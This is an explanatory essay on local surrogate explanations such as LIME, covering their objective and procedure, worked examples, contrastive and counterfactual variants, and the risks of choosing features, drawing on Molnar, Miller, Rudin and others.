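# The strengths and limits of local surrogate explanations

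## What a local surrogate explanation is

A local surrogate explanation is an account of why a machine learning model made one particular prediction. A machine learning model is a rule that a computer has derived from past examples for turning inputs into predictions, such as a patient's symptoms into a diagnosis or a comment into a probability of spam. Many of these rules are far too large to read, and companies often keep theirs secret while letting outsiders submit inputs. In both cases the model is called a *black-box model*, because people can query it for predictions but cannot see or follow how it makes them.

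To explain one prediction, an analyst makes many altered copies of the case, collects the black-box model's prediction for each, and fits a much simpler model, the *local surrogate*, to the results. The surrogate has to approximate the black-box model only near the original case, and it is simple enough for a person to read directly.

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works with any model, because it treats every model as a black box. Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 preprints that had cited the original paper by January 2025 in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), their survey of LIME's many variants. Programmers still maintain the software, and Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty released version 0.5.4 of the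 R package *lime* in December 2025.

### Why explain one prediction with a second model

Ribeiro and colleagues begin with the example of a doctor who must decide whether to act on a model's prediction that a patient has the flu. The prediction alone gives her nothing to check. If she also sees a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it, she can use her medical knowledge to judge whether those are sensible grounds, even though she knows nothing about how the model computes its answer.

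A *global* surrogate, by contrast, is a simple model meant to imitate the whole black-box model. A simple model can rarely match a complex one everywhere, and Ribeiro and colleagues regard explanations that are both readable and faithful across the whole model as an open challenge. Near a single case the task may be easier, much as a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. But some black-box models change their predictions in sudden steps, and the statistician Christoph Molnar objects in *Shapley Values*, a chapter of his textbook, that no theory shows why a straight-line approximation should work in general.

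Because the method only queries the model, the team that runs the model can replace it with a better one without changing the kind of list or tree that people receive as an explanation. The explanation can also use different features from the model. For example, a text classifier may compute with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and mean nothing to a reader, while the explanation refers to the words themselves. Features chosen so that people can understand them are called *interpretable features*.

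A surrogate explains the model's predictions, which may be wrong. In an example that Verena Haunschmid contributed to Molnar's book, an image classifier gave a photograph of a bowl of home-baked bread a 0.77 probability of being "Bagel". LIME marked the parts of the picture that pushed the classifier towards that label. Those parts looked reasonable, but the label was wrong because none of the bread had a hole in the middle. *Properties of Explanations*, another chapter of the book, distinguishes *fidelity*, which is how closely an explanation reproduces the black-box model's predictions, from accuracy, which is how well the explanation predicts the truth. *Local fidelity* is fidelity near the case being explained, so a surrogate can have high local fidelity even when the model is wrong about that case.

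### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a case $x$ as the solution to a minimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \operatorname{argmin}_{g \in G} \bigl[\, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) \,\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, and $f(x)$ is its prediction for the case $x$, usually the probability of one class. $G$ is the family of simple models the analyst will consider, such as all linear models, and $g$ is one member of that family. The function $\pi_x$ weights each altered copy by its closeness to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$ under those weights, and the penalty $\Omega(g)$ grows with the complexity of $g$. The "argmin" selects the $g$ that makes the sum of the loss and the penalty smallest, and this $g$ is the explanation, $\xi(x)$.

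For linear surrogates the paper uses a weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Each altered copy appears in two forms. The black-box model receives $z$, the copy in its original format. The surrogate receives $z'$, a string of ones and zeros recording which interpretable features the copy retains. $\mathcal{Z}$ is the whole collection of copies. For every copy one takes the gap between the two models' predictions, squares it, and multiplies by the weight, so that a large error far from the case can matter less than a small error close by. The weights come from

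$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is a distance between the case and the copy, and $\sigma$ is the *kernel width*, which decides how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The copies together with their weights make up the *neighbourhood*.

A linear surrogate has the form $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, which adds up the weights $w_g$ of the features that are present. (These are different from the weights $\pi_x$ on the copies.) The list of weights $w_g$ is a *feature attribution*, which measures how much each feature contributed to the prediction. An attribution over thousands of words would be too long to understand, so Ribeiro and colleagues set $\Omega(g)$ to zero when at most $K$ weights are nonzero and to infinity otherwise. An explanation limited to a small number $K$ of nonzero weights is a *sparse explanation*.

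With that choice of penalty, the practice is simpler than the formula. The analyst picks $K$ beforehand, and the software then minimises only the loss, as the chapter *LIME* in Molnar (2025), *Interpretable Machine Learning*, points out. A low $K$ gives a list that is easy to read, and a higher one may allow better fidelity. The mathematics does not determine how much fidelity to give up for readability.

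### The procedure

In use, the method comes down to five steps.

1. Choose the case, and the class whose probability needs explaining.
2. Alter the case many times over. In their experiments with product reviews Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 altered copies for each explanation.
3. Query the black-box model for its prediction on every copy.
4. Weight the copies by their closeness to the case.
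5. Fit the simple model to the weighted copies and read it.

For a linear surrogate, the fifth step selects $K$ features and then fits their weights. Finding the best set of $K$ features takes too much computation, so LIME approximates it with Lasso, a form of regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. When the penalty is large enough, every weight is zero. As the penalty is reduced, features enter one after another, and the selection stops at $K$ of them. Ordinary weighted least squares then sets their final weights. Most of the computing time goes to querying the original model. On a laptop in 2016, explaining a prediction from a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees, here 1,000) took under three seconds with 5,000 copies, while explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

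The second step depends on the data. For text, LIME makes each copy by deleting a random number of randomly chosen words. Some variants replace the deleted words with a placeholder, according to Knab and colleagues. For images, LIME divides the picture into *superpixels*, connected patches of similar colour, and greys out a random selection of them. It uses patches because an object is made up of many pixels, so deleting single pixels would hardly change the prediction.

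Tables need different treatment because a column such as body mass has no obvious "off" position. LIME draws a new value for each column separately, from a normal distribution with that column's mean and standard deviation in the training data. The copies therefore cluster around the average row of the table, wherever the case itself lies, and only the weights in the fourth step pull the fit back towards the case. Molnar calls this problematic, though he grants that copies farther from the case are more likely to receive a different prediction, which the surrogate needs in order to learn anything. In columns that hold categories, values can change at random to another category, as Gruber and Kopper describe in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*. Molnar's example for tables is a random forest that predicts the sex of penguins from their measurements. With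 $K$ set to two, the explanations for two birds used body mass and bill length, and higher values of either went with a lower probability of "female".

The surrogate need not be linear. Ribeiro and colleagues also name decision trees and falling rule lists, which are ordered series of if-then rules. A tree's complexity penalty can be its depth. The reader of a tree follows a few yes-or-no questions instead of comparing weights. Most published work, including the original experiments, uses sparse linear models.

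### A spam comment worked through

Molnar's clearest illustration uses the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". People had labelled this and 1,955 other comments on five music videos as spam or legitimate. The black-box model is a decision tree over word counts, too deep to read comfortably, and it gives the comment a 0.99 probability of being spam.

The comment has seven parts, counting the winking face, so each altered copy is a string of seven ones and zeros. The chapter shows five copies:

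| Altered comment | Probability of spam | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

Each copy's weight here is one minus the share of words removed, a simpler rule than the exponential formula above. The fourth copy is missing one of the seven words, so its weight is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86.

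These five rows are enough to show how minimizing the loss determines the explanation. Suppose the surrogate may use a single word plus a constant. If the word is "channel!", the surrogate can predict 0.17 without it and 0.99 with it, which matches every row, so the loss is zero. If the word is "For", the surrogate has to give one prediction for three copies whose true values are 0.17, 0.99 and 0.99. The best prediction is their weighted average, about 0.77, which leaves a loss of about 0.28. Every word except "channel!" leaves at least that much loss, so the surrogate uses "channel!" to explain the prediction.

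LIME's actual output for the comment is consistent with this, giving "channel!" a weight of 6.18 and the other listed words zero. The weight is a change in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of spam divided by the probability of no spam) rather than in probability, because the surrogate is fitted by logistic regression. *Local Surrogate (LIME)*, the same chapter in an earlier edition of the book, includes the code that fits it. Going from a probability of 0.17 to 0.99 raises the log-odds by 6.18.

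The tree gives a second comment, "PSY is a good guy", a 0.17 probability of spam. Removing words never changes the predicted class, so every weight is zero. This result is faithful, but a person would learn very little from it about why the comment was classified as legitimate.

### Molnar's assessment, and what he removed from it

Molnar's view of LIME is mixed. He says in its favour that sparse surrogates and short trees give explanations that are short and "possibly contrastive", and therefore suited to people. In *Human-friendly Explanations*, he draws on Miller's large survey of research on explanation to claim that people prefer one or two causes, contrasted with a situation in which the event would not have happened. His books are not quite consistent about contrast, however. In the chapter on Shapley values, he denies that local models such as LIME offer it at all.

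He identifies two main weaknesses in the method. The first is the difficulty of choosing the neighbourhood, which he considers its biggest problem with tabular data. The second is instability: two nearly identical cases can receive very different explanations, and so can a single case if the analyst repeats the sampling. He adds that a data scientist can manipulate LIME to hide a model's biases. He calls local surrogates very promising but still in development, with many problems to solve before anyone can apply them safely.

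In the earlier edition, directly after praising short explanations, Molnar wrote that he saw LIME mainly as a tool for lay readers and people with very little time. He judged it insufficient where the law might require someone to explain a prediction fully, and he said that having all the reasons instead of a few is useful for debugging a model. The 2025 web edition keeps the praise but omits those sentences. Molnar's summary of what is new in the third edition does not mention the change.

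The usual alternative to LIME is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. The values for all features sum to the difference between the prediction for this case and the average prediction. Most people compute them with software called SHAP.

Molnar keeps part of the older judgement in the new edition's discussion of Shapley values. He still says that Shapley values deliver a "full explanation", that LIME does not guarantee a fair division of the prediction among the features, and that LIME may suit laypeople better because it is selective. Shapley values are "full" only in the sense that they give every feature a number. They do not show how the model calculated its result, so neither method would satisfy a law that required the calculation. A short list might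 be enough if the law required only the main reasons and the list was correct.

The remark about debugging that Molnar deleted from the earlier edition is more open to dispute. Ribeiro and colleagues offer LIME partly as a way to find faults, and in their text experiments they showed people only six or ten words per prediction. If people can reliably catch a model's errors from lists that short, having all the reasons matters less for debugging than Molnar supposed.

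## Choosing the contrast and the number of reasons

How many reasons an explanation needs depends on what its reader wants to know, which the question "why?" alone seldom makes clear. Molnar's claim that people prefer one or two causes rests on Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller also concludes that people ask why an event P happened instead of some other event Q. LIME limits an explanation to K features, which suits the preference for few causes, but no step in its procedure establishes what Q is.

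### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this fact rather than that foil?" Miller illustrates the importance of the foil by asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but it doesn't help someone who wonders why she did not turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot was an equally good reason to do that.

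In 1990, Lipton turned this observation into a rule called the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller applies the idea to an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. In the program's simple scheme, spiders have eight legs, while beetles and flies both have six. Beetles have two eyes and flies have five. If someone asks why the program labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", the number of legs is a sufficient answer. If someone asks why it labelled another picture "fly" instead of "beetle", the answer is the number of eyes. The program needed six legs to reach "fly", but they don't explain this contrast because beetles have six too.

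Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, yet Lipton observes in *Making a Difference* that normally only the spark explains it. An analyst cannot draw this distinction by deleting features and watching how the prediction changes. Suppose a model predicts fire only when both oxygen and a spark are present. Deleting either one changes the prediction to no fire, so a surrogate fitted to the model would give the two equal weight.

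Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, argue that not every why-question has a foil. They think people who are just curious ask about the plain fact and need an unbroken chain of causes, while people who have encountered something unexpected ask for a contrast. On this view, an applicant who was refused a loan they expected needs a foil, but an engineer who wants to know how a model treats a certain kind of input does not.

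Experiments have found that people prefer explanations with fewer causes, sometimes even when several causes together are more likely. Miller describes an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall in which participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. Lombrozo later told people how common each condition was, using figures that made the separate causes together more likely than the single one. People still preferred the single cause, but less strongly. A reader's satisfaction with a short list of reasons is therefore poor evidence that the list is right.

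### A short list is not yet a contrast

A K-feature list is selective because it is limited to K features. It is contrastive only if the reader can tell which alternative the weights count against, and the list usually covers only one class. Molnar was therefore right to call such lists only "possibly contrastive".

The photograph of home-baked bread in his *LIME* chapter shows this gap. The classifier's top label was "Bagel", followed by "Strawberry" with a probability of 0.04. LIME produced a separate picture for each label, with helpful regions in green and harmful ones in red. A region that raises both probabilities would be green in both pictures, but it might not explain why "Bagel" ranked higher. Most viewers would also not have "Strawberry" in mind as the foil. Someone who can see that the bowl holds bread would ask why the classifier's top label was not one for bread.

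Each weight reflects a contrast between copies that keep a feature and copies that lack it. This is a contrast between possible causes, which Miller distinguishes from a contrast between outcomes. Reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" does not help either because, as Lipton showed, a proper answer to that question has to give all the causes of P, which the short list was meant to avoid.

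### Building the foil into the surrogate

The most direct remedy is to change what the surrogate imitates. Let $f_P$ and $f_Q$ be the black-box model's scores for the fact and the foil. Instead of fitting the surrogate to $f_P$ alone, the analyst fits it to the difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f_P(z) - f_Q(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

If the copies, their weights and the features stay the same, ordinary weighted least squares gives each feature a contrast weight equal to its weight for P minus its weight for Q. An image patch that adds 0.20 to one score and 0.18 to the other would rank high in two separate explanations, but its weight in the contrast is only 0.02. The analyst has to subtract before picking the K strongest features, because lists picked separately for each class may have different members, and both may omit a feature that separates the classes.

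With only two classes, this method adds no information. The two probabilities sum to one, so their difference is $2f_P - 1$, which doubles every weight but keeps their order the same. A yes-or-no decision needs a different contrast, such as one with a threshold.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used the same subtraction in a system that recommends exercise. One fictional client, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates, while many people would choose resistance training. A linear formula scores each exercise on intensity, goals and preferences, and the program subtracts one exercise's weighted scores from the other's, item by item. Pilates scores higher on flexibility and resistance training on muscle. Her preference for indoor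 activities cancels out because both exercises suit it. The subtraction was exact because the scoring formula was itself linear, whereas a difference between two surrogates would carry over the errors of both.

van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, object to comparing two ranked lists of features, because a feature can have the same rank in both and work in entirely different ways for the two classes. They fit a small decision tree instead. They weight and label the data as LIME does, but the tree learns only to separate the foil class from everything else. They then find the leaf, or end point, where the case lands, and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil. The questions that both paths share cancel out. If both paths pass through "income above 30,000" and part at "debt ratio above 0.3", the answer mentions only the debt ratio.

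Van der Waa and colleagues tested this on three small data sets with four kinds of model. Explanations averaged 1.33 conditions, although the data sets had between 4 and 13 features. The trees agreed well with the models they imitated, with an average F1 score (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) of 0.93. For three of the four models on the diabetes data, however, the average length was just below one condition, because the tree sometimes found no difference between fact and foil and so gave no explanation. The nearest foil leaf can also cover few data points or misclassify many of them. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest accepting a longer path to a more accurate leaf, but they did not test that or try the explanations on users.

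Their program uses the second most likely class as the foil, and they acknowledge that this may not be the contrast a user wants. Buçinca and colleagues raise the same objection to foils chosen by closeness in the model. They instead trained a second model on the choices of unassisted people and used its most likely wrong answer as the foil. Miller suggests falling back on the normal case, so that a patient with a glaucoma diagnosis would learn how she differs from typical people without one. No default is needed if the user can name the foil.

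### Reading a counterfactual off the surrogate

For a refused applicant, the natural foil is approval, and the most useful answer may be a *counterfactual*, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the outcome. The European Union's Court of Justice has pointed to this kind of information, about how a change in someone's data would have altered the result. A linear surrogate appears to make counterfactuals easy to find, since anyone can solve it for the change that reaches the threshold.

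Take an invented applicant. The black-box model gives her an approval score of 0.38, and the lender approves at 0.50. Her debt ratio (debt payments divided by income) is 0.45, and the surrogate's weight on that ratio is −0.8. She is 0.12 short, so the cut she needs is

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.38}{0.8} = 0.15$$

The surrogate therefore predicts that cutting the ratio from 0.45 to 0.30 would suffice. The analyst makes only that change and queries the real model, which returns 0.44. The cut changed the output by 0.06, half of what the surrogate predicted, and the lender would refuse her again. One query was enough to find the mistake, and anyone using a surrogate should make that query before passing on a counterfactual.

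White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, turned this check into a measurement. Their system, CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression), starts at the case and moves one feature in regular steps, querying the black-box model until the predicted class flips. That gives the actual change needed. CLEAR then solves its own local regression for the same change. The distance between the two is the *counterfactual fidelity error*:

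$$\text{error} = |\,\text{estimated change} - \text{actual change}\,|$$

In one of their examples, a neural network predicted a 0.69 probability of diabetes for a patient. On a rescaled axis, the regression estimated that a glucose change of −0.512 would change the network's classification, but the actual change needed was −0.557, so the error was 0.045. For the invented applicant, if further queries showed that the model reaches 0.50 only at a debt ratio of 0.20, the actual change would be −0.25 and the error 0.10.

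They compared CLEAR with LIME's algorithms on five public data sets, with 100 test cases each, and repeated every experiment 20 times. They gave LIME 15,000 copies per explanation, up to 14 features and a choice of kernel widths, and switched off its default conversion of numbers into ranges. The table gives the share of estimates that passed, meaning their error was below 0.25. In the last column, CLEAR also added the actual flipping points to the data it fits its regression on.

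| Data set | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with flipping points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris (flowers) | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit card default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The averages in the middle column are about 20% for LIME and 62% for CLEAR, so the improvement of "over 40%" in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. The last column overstates CLEAR's performance, because its regression was fitted to the same points that the test uses to score it.

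The credit card data show why a modeller might miss the problem. LIME's regressions had an adjusted R² (the share of variation that a regression accounts for, corrected for its number of terms) of about 0.7 and classified more than 94% of test cases correctly, yet only 12% of their counterfactuals passed. This was partly because LIME's estimate for the case itself missed the model's prediction by 8 percentage points. If the model gives a case 0.40 and the surrogate gives it 0.48, the surrogate's estimate needs to rise by only 0.02 to reach a threshold of 0.50, while the model's prediction needs to rise by 0.10. With the same slope, the surrogate's counterfactual would make only a fifth of the change needed. CLEAR prevents this by forcing its regression through the case. It also draws its data from both sides of the decision boundary, while LIME's weights concentrate on the case.

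White and d'Avila Garcez anticipate the objection that LIME was never designed to produce counterfactuals, and answer that a satisfactory explanation must include what would have happened if things had been different. Their answer is persuasive when the explanation is for a refused applicant, but less so when it is for a moderator who only wants to know which word made a comment look like spam. They also devised the measure and adjusted CLEAR to do well on it. The size of the gap between CLEAR and LIME is therefore less important than LIME's low scores, which are a strong reason not to treat its weights as instructions for changing an outcome.

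White and d'Avila Garcez argue that a surrogate is still useful when a direct search can find the flipping point. In their example, Mr Jones would have got his loan on a salary of \$35,000 instead of \$32,000. He needs an equation as well, because that fact does not explain why the model gave him a 0.75 probability of default, or reveal that years of employment count only for people who earn less than \$34,000. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) likewise calls for both an equation and counterfactual instances, and observes that LIME supplies the equation but would need enhancing to produce the instances. The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes one such enhancement, LIME-C, in which Ramon and colleagues connect attributions like LIME's to a search for counterfactuals.

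### Whether contrast helps people

The best evidence comes from the exercise experiment. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 participants and kept 628 for analysis. Each participant chose the best of seven exercises for five fictional clients without help, then for fourteen with whatever help their group was assigned, and then for five more without help. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation with a one-sided explanation that listed everything in its favour. Two groups saw a comparison with a foil, which the program predicted for one group and chose at random for the other. The last group gave their own answer first, and the program used it as the foil.

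In the final round, after adjustment for initial performance, participants without AI got 32% right. Those who had seen one-sided explanations got 39%, those who had seen a random foil got 41%, and those who had seen a predicted foil got 47%. The advantage of predicted foils over one-sided explanations was modest but statistically significant (p = 0.02). Explanations with random and predicted foils had the same short, contrastive form, so these results suggest that the choice of foil matters more than the format, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

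Showing a contrast did not make people less likely to follow bad advice. The simulated AI was wrong in about four tasks out of fourteen, and participants followed its wrong recommendations 58% of the time, whether they had seen one-sided explanations or predicted foils. This was an unfavorable test of contrast, because whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too. Overall accuracy with the AI's help was also similar, at 56% with predicted foils and 58% with one-sided explanations.

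This experiment did not test LIME. Its explanations came from a known scoring formula, with a language model writing the text, so they were close to faithful by design. The participants were crowdworkers, and the experiment measured how well they learned to choose exercises in the short term, not how well they understood the AI. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) separates the two by asking participants to estimate both the true answer and the AI's prediction. It compares feature importance scores, counterfactuals that give either a single value or an interval, and no explanation.

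Recent studies in other fields report mixed results for contrastive explanations. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), supervisors of a ship's collision-avoidance system generally found them effective and satisfactory, but their answers also suggested a higher workload. One participant thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies software agents that act on represented beliefs, desires and intentions, found contrastive explanations significantly shorter than full ones. It treats preference and effectiveness as separate questions, because people may prefer less effective explanations. It also cites an experiment on autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding, although participants became significantly better at assigning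 accountability for a collision or near miss.

Researchers need to test whether an explanation helped people, not just ask them. Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how much participants had learned and how competent they felt. Participants who had to answer before the AI contradicted them felt less competent and less autonomous than those who saw a predicted foil from the start, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they learned.

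### How many reasons to give

Some evidence favours longer explanations. Miller describes an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes) of explanations for a program that recommends songs. Participants who received explanations that were both sound and complete understood the program best, but needed more effort to do so. Completeness mattered more than soundness, and participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. A faithful LIME list with a low K is also sound but incomplete. But the participants were trying to work out how the program behaved in general, so the result applies better to a developer than to someone who has asked about one decision.

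White and d'Avila Garcez measured how much a low limit reduces fidelity. When they allowed CLEAR's regression 8 terms on the income data, 35% of its counterfactuals passed. The share rose to 76% with 11 terms and 80% with 14, and did not improve with more. On the credit card data, it rose from 27% to 38% and then levelled off. Some of these terms are squares or products of features, so the number of terms does not correspond one to one with LIME's K, but an analyst can still raise the limit until fidelity stops improving.

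That point may be far above the one or two causes people want to read. In LIME, K limits both what the surrogate may use and what the reader sees. CLEAR sensibly avoids this conflict by fitting the longer equation first. If a user cares mainly about glucose and body mass, it then substitutes the patient's actual values for all the other features. The result is a short equation in two features that still takes account of the others. It holds only as long as those other values stay the same, and readers need to know that.

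### What a short answer leaves out

An applicant who acts on a short explanation may change something that the explanation omitted. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe an applicant who is told to increase her income and reduce her debt. She moves to a better-paid job, but the model also uses length of employment, which the move resets to zero, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation was accurate, but it left out what she should keep the same, so she had no way of knowing that length of employment mattered.

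Barocas and colleagues call such answers feature-highlighting explanations and identify four assumptions behind their usefulness. They discuss counterfactuals and the principal reasons that United States lenders must state after refusing credit, but a K-feature surrogate also explains a decision by selecting a few features.

The job change breaks the assumption that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. "Increase your income" could mean a new job, a raise or longer hours, and each affects other features differently. Someone who waits six months for a raise gains income and length of employment together, and may need a smaller raise than the explanation stated. A linear surrogate hides these connections because it has a separate weight for each feature, and readers naturally imagine changing one feature while the rest stay fixed.

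Another assumption is that the training data can put different features on a common scale. To find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, a program needs a rule for how much income is equivalent to a year in a job. The year might be equivalent to \$5,000 based on one lender's data and \$10,000 based on another's, so the same person could get different recommendations from the two lenders. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for her. That difficulty also varies between applicants, so choosing the "easiest" change is hard to automate.

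The features may also matter elsewhere in a person's life. An applicant who wants a new job for its better health insurance would be foolish to stay where he is just to increase his length of employment, while a higher income would benefit him well beyond the loan. The lender knows little about this. It could collect more data about him, but Barocas and colleagues point out that it would then be invading his privacy to respect his autonomy.

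Counterfactual advice assumes that the model will not change, that moving further in the recommended direction always helps, and that there are only two outcomes. But lenders retrain their models, so an applicant who spends a year following the advice may then be judged by a different model. Wachter and colleagues propose treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job and penalise those with five or more, so that an applicant who stays too long ends up worse off. Loans also come at different interest rates, so advice that gets someone a loan at a high rate may not help her get a lower one, and she may not realise that a lower one was possible.

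Whoever chooses the target and the features therefore has considerable power over the applicant. A lender could explain how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most profit. It could also list only features that are easy to change, even if the decision depended mainly on something the applicant cannot change. Barocas and colleagues give race as an example, and worry that a counterfactual could convince people that they could have avoided a discriminatory refusal. The easiest feature to change may not be the one that counted most against the applicant, and a list limited to K features may have room for only one of them.

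Offering several counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, would return some of that choice to the applicant. But each additional answer reveals more of the model, and Barocas and colleagues think firms are unlikely to adopt these remedies unless the model is protected from disclosure.

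## Choosing the features the explanation is written in

An explanation can include only the features that the analyst gives the surrogate, and these often differ from the ones the model uses. Usually the analyst has deliberately translated the model's inputs into something readable, such as words or patches of an image. But a surrogate can also reproduce the model's predictions by putting weight on a feature the model never uses. A reader who sees only the finished list of features cannot tell a good translation from this mistake.

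### From readable features back to the model's inputs

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives "a squared sum of a room temperature and its height" as an example of an opaque feature. Most people could not judge whether it is a sensible basis for a prediction, though they could judge this for the room's temperature alone. The right features also depend on the audience, since a doctor can use more detail about a diagnosis than the patient's family can.

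The black-box model cannot read the surrogate's string of ones and zeros, $z'$, so LIME needs a rule that turns each string into an input the model accepts. If $h_x$ stands for that rule, then

$$z = h_x(z'), \qquad g(z') \approx f\bigl(h_x(z')\bigr)$$

The surrogate $g$ therefore imitates the model and the rule together, and any oddity in the rule affects the weights.

For text and images, LIME usually deletes words or covers patches, and a text classifier computes its embeddings from the remaining words. Molnar's *LIME* chapter describes a model trained on the principal components of a survey, which are weighted combinations of the answers. The analyst can change the answer to one question, recompute the components and query the model. A lay reader then learns which answers mattered, rather than that the third component was high.

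Removing features works best for text, because most text classifiers accept inputs of any length and a word can be deleted completely. But the usual scheme treats each distinct word as one feature, so it ignores word order and gives "not" and "bad" separate weights in a review that calls a film "not bad". Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, suggest grouping neighbouring words to capture these dependencies. They also point out that the choice of interpretable features defines the question that the explanation answers.

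### When the surrogate relies on something the model does not use

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate can perform almost identically to a black-box model while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. By her account, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that depended on race, then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may well not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She objects only that the linear model could not show that COMPAS depends on race beyond that correlation.

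A surrogate can credit the wrong feature even when it has access to the right one. Suppose a score is 1 for anyone with two or more past arrests and 0 for everyone else. Of the four people in the records, two are in group B, with zero and one arrests, and two are in group A, with two and three. A linear surrogate that can use both arrests and group fits these scores perfectly by giving group A a weight of 1 and arrests a weight of 0. Arrests alone would not fit, because a straight line cannot jump at two arrests, but the groups happen to divide at exactly that point. The fit is perfect, so a fidelity score computed on these records would not reveal the mistake.

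The surrogate above fails even if surrogates are meant only to predict how a model behaves near a case, not to show how it calculates. A defender could argue for this narrower standard, and Ribeiro and colleagues do define local fidelity in terms of behaviour. The surrogate predicts a score of 0 for someone in group B with three arrests, but the actual score is 1. The records contained no such person, so nothing in the fitting could expose the error.

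Now suppose the analyst can query the score and tries every combination of zero to three arrests with either group. The same kind of surrogate, fitted to these eight results with each counted equally, gives arrests a weight of 0.4 and group a weight of 0. The defence therefore holds when the analyst has varied the feature in the model's own input, independently of the other features, and the reader wants to know how the output responds.

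LIME's usual procedure for tables meets the independence condition because it draws each column separately. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove that an input the model ignores receives a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. Their proof assumes many copies and no preselection of features. Molnar criticises independent sampling because it produces unlikely rows, such as combinations of measurements that no real animal has. But independent sampling protects against the mistake Rudin describes, which could return if the sampler kept the correlations to make the copies more realistic.

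The defence fails when the reader needs to know why the model made a decision. Rudin imagines a defendant receiving an automated explanation that the model predicts an arrest "because you are black". If the model has no input for race, that explanation is false, even if it closely matches the model's scores. Creditors who must give accurate reasons for refusing a loan have the same problem. Conversely, a weight of zero on race does not show that a model treats racial groups alike, because criminal history can carry much of the same information.

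Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. Those terms suit a surrogate fitted to past records. LIME's weights are also summaries, but of experiments on the model, which are better evidence than past records of what affects its output.

### What patches cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain some models, such as one that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the entire picture, so deleting half the patches leaves it in the other half. The surrogate's weights apply to individual patches, so none of them can represent the tint of the whole picture.

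An explanation that highlights a plausible region may still not show what the model does with it. LIME may mark the car in a photograph that a model labels "car", but *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that this does not establish whether the model would recognise a car of another colour. Rudin makes a related point about attention maps, which show where in an image a network looks. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were essentially the same, so they could not show what the network did with the marked regions.

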